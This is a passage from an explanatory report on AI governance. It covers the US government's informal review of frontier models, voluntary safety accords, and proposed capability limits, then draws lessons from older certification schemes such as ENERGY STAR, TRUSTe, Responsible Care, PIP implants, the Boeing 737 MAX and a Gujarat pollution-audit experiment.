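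Whether this is licensing depends on how much the formalities matter. The framework is formally voluntary, since no published rule makes it unlawful to release a frontier model without a government review. But a company that skips the review now knows that the government can use export law to shut off its product after launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the events of June as proof of its prediction that the order would produce an involuntary approval system. Timothy B. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reach the same conclusion from quite different political starting points.

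They are right about the effect, at least for the largest companies, but a normal licensing system publishes its criteria and this one does not. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without releasing it, and in November it was still refusing to share information about it. An applicant for an ordinary licence can find out what it has to prove and challenge a refusal, while a company in OpenAI's position can mainly negotiate. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

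Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* is harsher, calling it "an arbitrary, post-hoc system without any rhyme or reason". It suggests that the government was not really alarmed by the models but wanted to punish Anthropic after quarrelling with it for almost a year over military uses of Claude. The restriction on OpenAI, which had no part in the quarrel, weakens that explanation. The suspicion remains, however, because without published criteria a company cannot prove that officials treated it unfairly. Anthropic itself accepts that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but objects to the way this one did it.

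RANE objects that holding back American models could slow innovation and help Chinese competitors, which would be a concern even in a well-run system. This is a real drawback if the review takes long, though a month's delay seems modest for a model with a serious chance of helping attackers. Nobody outside the process can judge whether these models posed that risk.

On 29 September the administration returned to voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the audits are to be independent and that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The 2023 commitments included neither independent audits nor such a board. *Trump's AI "constitution"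 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) is more critical, summing up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

### A proposal for agreed limits

If competition makes it hard for one company to stop, the companies could agree to stop together. Amodei called for something like this in September. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limits over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, 2026).

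Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it always assigns a probability of one in four to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4. A better model that always assigns one in two has a perplexity of 2. Perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model and an agreed set of texts can calculate it, without a long argument about whether the model has really reached a biological threshold.

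Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Such training can make a model much better at tasks such as breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous.

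Kaplan's objection is strong against using perplexity as the only measure, but weaker against using it as one of several, alongside tests of specific dangerous abilities. Either way, somebody has to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate before it passes a limit. If each company decides for itself, the plan would amount to the Seoul promise with a shared threshold. Anthropic has already shown how a company can back out of such a promise when its rivals do not stop.

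## Energy labels, chemical plants and privacy seals: how older voluntary schemes changed

Other industries ran voluntary schemes long before AI companies made safety commitments, and three American ones lasted long enough for investigators and economists to test them. ENERGY STAR is a government label for energy-efficient products, Responsible Care is the chemical industry's code of conduct, and TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites. All three began by relying heavily on what companies reported about themselves. ENERGY STAR and Responsible Care later added outside checks. TRUSTe was supposed to check the websites it certified, but it paid $200,000 to settle charges that it had skipped many of those checks.

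### Energy labels for products that did not exist

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched ENERGY STAR in 1992 to help buyers find efficient computers, and the Department of Energy joined in 1996. By 2009 the label covered more than 40,000 models, which were generally 10 to 25 per cent more efficient than federal law required. To get the label, a manufacturer filled in a form with the product's energy figures and certified that they met the criteria. Makers of compact fluorescent bulbs, unlike makers of refrigerators, also had to send results from an accredited laboratory.

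Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested how easily a fraudulent company could get the ENERGY STAR label. For *Energy Star Program* (2010), investigators created four sham manufacturers with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. ENERGY STAR accepted all four as partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products, of which the programme approved 15, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

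One of the approved products was a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. It went through an automated system, and EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description because the energy figures were plausible. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. Officials queried a dehumidifier that was supposedly 20 per cent more efficient than any on their list, but accepted an email in which the sham manufacturer confirmed the figure. Real companies found the sham companies on the ENERGY STAR website and tried to buy from them.

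Products did much worse if their category required independent verification:

| | Submitted | Approved | Rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside check required | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside check required | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two rejected products were a ventilating fan and a light bulb. Officials contacted the body that was supposed to have tested the fan and learned that it hadn't. They were less careful with a room air cleaner, whose picture showed a feather duster stuck to a space heater. The investigators had left out the file number of its safety test, but officials only asked whether it met the standard and accepted an emailed yes. Four products are a small sample, but the air cleaner shows that requiring an outside check achieves little if nobody confirms that it took place.

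Every product in the test was fraudulent, so the results show how easily a dishonest manufacturer could get the label but don't measure how many real manufacturers did. Officials told GAO that they also tested products after sale and that manufacturers reported each other's false claims. Rivals' complaints had indeed led the Department of Energy to act over LG's refrigerators. But the EPA's after-sale tests covered only high-volume products, and customers had already bought them by then. The EPA's inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence that self-certification worked.

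The EPA had begun to change the scheme before GAO published its report in March 2010. A plan from December 2009 called for approved laboratories and trade organisations to test products in most categories before certification. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) notes that the agency did add third-party verification. GAO's investigation came too early to show what the new tests cost or how many false claims they stopped, and its best evidence for them is the fan and the bulb.

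### Why privacy seals attracted the wrong websites

Companies with the most to hide may be the keenest to join a lax scheme, a problem economists call adverse selection. Customers already trust a well-known shop, so a privacy seal adds little to its reputation. A site that plans to flood its users with junk mail has much more to gain from looking safe. If both can get the seal equally easily, the junk mailer has the stronger reason to apply.

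TRUSTe began with a group of reputable companies that preferred private certification to regulation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the sites' assessments of their own practices. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether its seal identified trustworthy sites.

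The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form it found, so that it could trace any junk mail to the site responsible. It also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman compared SiteAdvisor's ratings for about half a million popular websites:

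| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without one | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test. About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had it, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy ones. Most certified sites were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these rates would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

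Certified sites may do worse on an automated test because they tend to be complicated, which gives them more ways to fail. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which gave him some interest in showing that its data were useful.

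TRUSTe called the study's method false and said that many of the worst sites were no longer on its list, according to Virus Bulletin's *Web trust symbol can't be trusted* (2006). TRUSTe (2006) added that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Neither figure rules out adverse selection, because the applicants may have been worse than average to begin with.

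A better defence is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe's rules did not cover. One address given to Maxmoolah, a certified site, received 485 emails a week, but TRUSTe did not limit how much mail a site could send. TRUSTe may therefore have applied its criteria correctly. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, and few would have read the criteria.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. By SiteAdvisor's later ratings, none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8 per cent in January 2000 and 3.4 per cent in January 2006. Edelman suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites then exploited before users noticed. The trend is only approximate, because sites may have behaved differently before SiteAdvisor tested them.

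TRUSTe did little to remove bad members. It had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change. BBBOnLine, a rival seal program, examined applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. About 7 would have been untrustworthy at the rate for uncertified sites, so the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications and later closed its privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

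In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe had missed more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and January 2013, while claiming on its website that it recertified companies every year. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, less than $200 for each alleged missed recertification. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process and requires more detailed reports on its children's privacy programme. The order doesn't set a standard that websites must meet to earn a seal, so TRUSTe could comply by accurately describing a weak check.

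### Chemical companies assess themselves

In December 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. This and other accidents that decade damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls found that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had reason to worry about accidents at its competitors' plants.

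The industry's main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. The code contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. Members had to keep reducing pollution, for example, but a company could technically comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to verify it, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

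In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other companies. They used government records of toxic releases from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

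Members' plants were dirtier than comparable ones when the scheme began, and in the main calculations they improved more slowly afterwards. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so it is safer to conclude that the code didn't help than that it did harm. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could advertise a large reduction without having done better than companies outside the scheme.

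The evidence for adverse selection is mixed, although the study is often read as a case of it. Companies already in the association had to adopt the code to stay, so many did not seek it out to deflect criticism. Later joiners also looked much like existing members. The slow improvement fits moral hazard, in which companies make less effort once membership protects them from criticism.

Later research partly supports this. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership made pollution worse, according to Vidovic and colleagues.

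The same two researchers found a much more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, put the reduction at only 0.66 accidents. Both estimates show a benefit, but its size is uncertain. A plausible reason that the results were better for accidents than for pollution is that an explosion costs the company money and makes the news, while a slight increase in emissions may do neither.

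### Outside certification arrives in 2005

The association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, overhauled the code in 2002. Government regulation already covered most of what the code required. According to Quality Digest, 87 per cent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 per cent did by 2002. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that when a reporter asked about King and Lenox's findings, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

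From 2005, members had to have their management systems certified. Independent auditors had to visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew the certificate every three years. A company could no longer just declare that it was following the code, which had been the most obvious weakness of the original scheme.

Third-party certification does not seem to have reduced pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found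 no statistically significant average effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

The most likely explanation is that auditors checked whether a company had procedures for setting and reviewing environmental goals, and the certificate did not require any particular level of emissions. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for AI companies have the same limitation. Responsible Care's certification was modelled on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies in which plants certified under that standard cut pollution more than others. But companies usually choose ISO 14001, whereas the chemical association imposed certification on all its members, including unwilling ones. Procedures may therefore help mainly the companies that already want to improve.

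Outside pressure might have made more difference. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's safety body, which could turn to a government regulator. The safety body twice passed its assessments of a member to the regulator, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King later concluded, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and often use third parties to check them.

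### Volunteering to avoid a law

The threat of regulation can also lead an industry to create a voluntary scheme. The chemical association adopted Responsible Care partly because it expected stricter rules after Bhopal, and its former president Fred Webber called the code "the industry's franchise to operate". Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, explain how such a scheme can forestall a law. Campaigning for a law takes time and money, and if companies improve enough by themselves, people who wanted the law no longer campaign because it would add too little to be worth the effort.

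Suppose a chemical plant emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and each tonne it cuts is worth $1 million to the people living nearby. A law would force it to cut 50 tonnes, but campaigning for the law would cost residents $20 million. If the plant does nothing, residents gain $30 million by campaigning ($50 million in benefits minus the $20 million cost), so they campaign.

If the plant volunteers to cut *x* tonnes, the law would add only 50 − *x*. Campaigning is then worthwhile for residents only if 50 − *x* > 20, so the plant can prevent it by cutting 30 tonnes. At $400,000 a tonne, the plant spends $12 million instead of the $20 million it would spend under the law. Residents get a smaller cut but save the cost of the campaign, so they are as well off as they would be under the law.

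Small changes to the example make the public better or worse off:

| Situation | Public's gain from campaigning | Public's gain from the voluntary cut |
|---|---|---|
| The law is certain to pass, and the plant cuts 30 tonnes | 50 − 20 = $30m | $30m |
| A campaign has an 80% chance of success, and the plant cuts 25 tonnes | (0.8 × 50) − 20 = $20m | $25m |
| The plant promises 30 tonnes but cuts 10 | 50 − 20 = $30m | $10m |
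| A second town benefits equally but would not help to campaign | 50 + 50 − 20 = $80m | 30 + 30 = $60m |

The public gains when a campaign might fail. The plant then has to cut only 25 tonnes to prevent one, because the law would add an expected benefit of 0.8 × $25 million = $20 million, no more than the campaign costs. Residents still do better than by campaigning, because the voluntary cut is certain and they don't have to pay for a campaign.

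The public loses if residents believe a promise that the plant doesn't keep. Self-assessment makes this more likely, because residents cannot see the difference between 30 tonnes and 10. A company may also keep its promise only until the pressure fades, much as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. And the plant needs to satisfy only the people who would otherwise campaign, so if the second town is too poor or too poorly organised to join in, its losses do not affect the plant's decision.

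Thomas Lyon, one of the three economists, argues in Regulation's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (2003) that the public is unlikely to suffer, because campaigners who find the voluntary effort inadequate still have the resources to push for a law. That is true as long as campaigners can measure the effort. With Responsible Care, they could measure it only because the government already required plants to report their toxic releases, and even then the first large study appeared a decade after the scheme began.

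There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues found that toxic releases fell as membership of conservation groups grew, which they used as a measure of how likely regulation was. This doesn't show whether the public was better off than it would have been under a law. Responsible Care also didn't prevent regulation permanently, and by 2002 government rules covered most of its content.

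A single company may even volunteer in order to bring about a stricter law. In 1988 DuPont, the largest producer of the refrigerants known as CFCs, promised to stop making them by 1999, after new evidence that they damaged the ozone layer. Two years later governments agreed to phase them out worldwide by 2000. DuPont was ahead in developing substitutes, so it stood to gain more from the ban than its competitors did. Its promise also showed governments that a phase-out was affordable, which a company trying to avoid regulation would not want them to know.

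Lyon is more critical of voluntary programmes run by governments. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on energy, abandoned it within months under pressure from industry, and turned to subsidies and voluntary programmes, including an ENERGY STAR scheme for buildings. Such programmes can achieve something when a law has no chance of passing. But if companies expect a helpful voluntary programme to replace any law they defeat, they have more reason to spend money fighting the law.

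## Breast implants, aircraft and factory audits: what happens when the company picks or supplies its checker

Companies usually choose and pay their outside certifiers, which gives the certifiers a reason to keep the client happy even though they have no product of their own to sell. In some industries the checkers are the company's own staff. A French manufacturer sold fraudulent breast implants for more than seven years under valid certificates, and Boeing employees approved much of the design of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months. An experiment with factory audits in India tested what happens when someone other than the factory chooses and pays the auditor and re-checks the auditor's work.

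### Certified implants with the wrong gel

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. To save money, it filled many of them with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. Criminal investigators dated the switch to October 2002, according to a 2023 ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). French health inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. French courts convicted its managers of fraud.

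Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants by 2010. Early studies found high rates of rupture, and health authorities advised women to have the implants removed. PIP had used its two gels at random, so a woman could find out which one she had only through surgery.

EU law required a notified body to approve the implants before sale, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004, after the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also certified the design, using a file PIP supplied. Its auditors carried out eight assessments at the factory between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance, and the auditors never physically inspected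 an implant.

Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant production would have exposed the fraud. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Accounts differ on how well PIP hid this. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that it falsified invoices so that its purchases of medical gel looked normal. The Cour de cassation reports that PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but left the records of the approved gel unchanged. The court's version is probably more reliable, because it draws on the criminal investigation. It is also worse for the certifier, because it means the lack of purchases was visible in records its auditors had checked.

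Employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have uncovered it, and that asking the gel's supplier how much it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

### What the certifier had to inspect

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued their certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law had required of the certifier. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice delivers its judgment in the case* (2017) says that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court added that notified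 bodies exist to protect patients, but left their liability to national law.

National courts then reached different results, sometimes within the same country:

| Year | Court | Ruling on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable to 1,599 women and six distributors |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable, reversing the 2013 ruling |
| 2017 | Toulon commercial court, in a second case | Liable to a group of more than 20,000 women |
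| 2017 | Germany's Federal Court of Justice | Not liable to Schmitt |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the first case to Paris |
| 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, in the second case | Liable to 13,456 women |
| 2023 | Cour de cassation, in the second case | Negligent, but a new court must decide the damages |

The first case came back to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). In the second, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence rejected another 6,205 claims because the women's documents did not show that they had the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). The successful claimants were to receive €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

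The German and French courts disagreed mainly about the facts. The German court held that Schmitt's evidence did not show that TÜV Rheinland knew, or should have known, about the fraud before she received her implants. The French courts had statements from the auditors, who told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in an audit. The auditors had repeatedly looked at PIP's purchasing department from November 2004. The Cour de cassation therefore considered the mismatch between gel and implants an obvious warning sign that required an unannounced visit.

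The same court overturned the award of damages because the appeal judges had contradicted themselves. They had blamed the certifier for certificates going back to April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004. Women who received their implants before that audit may now struggle to show that the certifier's negligence harmed them. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two other French rulings, from 2024, that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or otherwise justified inspections.

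TÜV Rheinland replies in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. Both points are correct, but a victim of fraud can also be negligent. The first point is a reasonable legal defence, but it reflects badly on the certificate, because a patient would naturally assume that somebody had looked at the implants. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that this kind of certification is not designed to detect fraud and largely depends on companies' willingness to follow the rules.

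The Cour de cassation found that TÜV Rheinland had lacked care and vigilance, but did not find that it had been lenient with PIP to keep its business. The case is therefore stronger evidence about what certifiers inspect than about how being paid by the manufacturer affects them.

### Stricter rules and a shortage of assessors

The EU replaced the old law with Regulation 2017/745. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples. They must also check that the quantity of raw materials matches the number of finished products, the calculation that would have exposed PIP. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen note that the Regulation contains every duty that Schmitt had wrongly believed notified bodies already had. It also sets stricter standards for notified bodies' independence and expertise, and requires member states to supervise them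 more closely. It still doesn't specify when a notified body must compensate patients.

Existing notified bodies had to qualify again under the new rules, and many devices already on sale needed new certificates. The EU first delayed the Regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. The European Commission reported that by October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Only 36 notified bodies had qualified by January 2023, and most of the old certificates were due to expire by May 2024.

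The Commission feared that hospitals would run short of safe devices whose makers were waiting for an assessor. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the deadline to December 2027 for the riskiest devices, including breast implants, and to December 2028 for most others. An implant certified under the old rules could now stay on sale until 17 years after inspectors discovered PIP's fraud. To qualify for the extension, device manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024.

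The delay was probably the lesser evil by 2023, since stricter assessment does not help a patient who cannot get a pacemaker. But lawmakers had made the assessments more demanding and the assessors harder to approve at the same time, without ensuring there would be enough assessors. A similar shortage helped delay the AI Act's high-risk duties.

### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of every new American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers at Boeing and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected these engineers and managed them in its own unit. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45.

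The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with flight-control software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. MCAS could activate repeatedly and relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

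This change never received a full review. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents describing it. The FAA's test pilots knew about the new version, but important certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

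On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane's nose down repeatedly until it crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome "catastrophic". A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, and it found no evidence that they had told the FAA. The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived potential undue pressure. The survey does not establish that pressure kept anyone silent about MCAS.

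Delegation doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The pilots could still have deceived the FAA if it had employed every checker itself, although the agency's engineers might have asked more questions.

There is also a good case for delegation. The people who built a new flight-control system usually understand it best, and a regulator would struggle to hire enough engineers with the same knowledge. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. Large US airlines had gone almost a decade with only one passenger death in an accident while manufacturers did much of the checking. The stronger criticism is that the FAA handed over, or never saw, the part of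 the design that most needed independent review.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA must approve the individual engineers whom a manufacturer selects to act for it.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of software that can change the flight path without a pilot's command.
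- The FAA must review the assumptions behind critical design features, including how quickly pilots will react, before it delegates decisions about them.
- Managers who interfere with these engineers' work can face fines.

The engineers still depend on Boeing for their pay and careers. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made retaliation against them harder, but thought it was still possible, particularly through decisions on salaries and on whom to furlough in a downturn.

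### An experiment with 473 factories

Neither case can show what would have happened under a different arrangement. The best evidence on that comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its most polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost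 around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers assigned 233 to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace that auditor.
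2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

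Near the end of the second year the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit, compared with the re-checks | 29 percentage points | About 5 percentage points |
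| Soot and dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit in the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of soot and dust readings as above the limit, while the re-checks put 59 per cent above it. A reading slightly under the limit kept the plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously clean. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, but some readings still clustered just below the limit, which suggests that some auditors continued to cheat.

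Some firms worked in both groups at the same time, and the same firm reported higher pollution at plants it audited under the new rules. The difference was therefore not simply due to better auditors joining the reformed system. The auditors' incentives seem to have mattered more than their character or competence.

Plants in the reformed system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than the comparison group's. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings.

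The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution and often remained above the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator punished extreme pollution far more often. It threatened to close a plant, or ordered its electricity cut off, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was below one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them.

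A rough calculation put the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. The experiment also lasted only two years, and they warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

Gujarat adopted much of the package in 2015, the date given in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require random assignment and a second check of auditors' work. The regulator also adopted fees set in advance, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which helped fund the study.

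### Who chooses, who pays, who re-checks and what they inspect

| | PIP | Boeing 737 MAX | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, reformed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the checker | PIP | Boeing | The plant | Researchers, at random |
| Who paid | PIP | Boeing | The plant | A central fund |
| Who re-checked the work | Member states supervised notified bodies | A small FAA office | The regulator, mostly as a formality | Engineering colleges, without warning |
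| What the checker inspected | The quality system and design file | Designs, analyses and test results | Pollution, at least on paper | Pollution |

The experiment shows that the four parts of the reform worked in combination, but not how much each contributed. Every plant in the reformed group simultaneously got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and the possibility of a re-check. There were too few plants to test the parts separately.

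Duflo and colleagues argue that some parts of the reform would do little alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could keep the money and still invent the readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for real measurements. Re-checks would be weaker if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. This reasoning is persuasive, but the experiment did not test it.

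There is some separate evidence for the bonus. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar change in the other group. But the bonus started for everyone in the reformed group at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump. The evidence for re-checks is weaker still. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately after one of their client plants received a surprise check, which suggests that they noticed the risk and became more careful.

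Independence gives an auditor less reason to ignore problems, but the PIP case illustrates that someone must also tell the auditor to examine the product. The Gujarat experiment could not test this because all its auditors were supposed to measure the same thing. Even a randomly assigned, centrally paid auditor might have missed PIP's gel if they had examined only the company's procedures on an announced visit.

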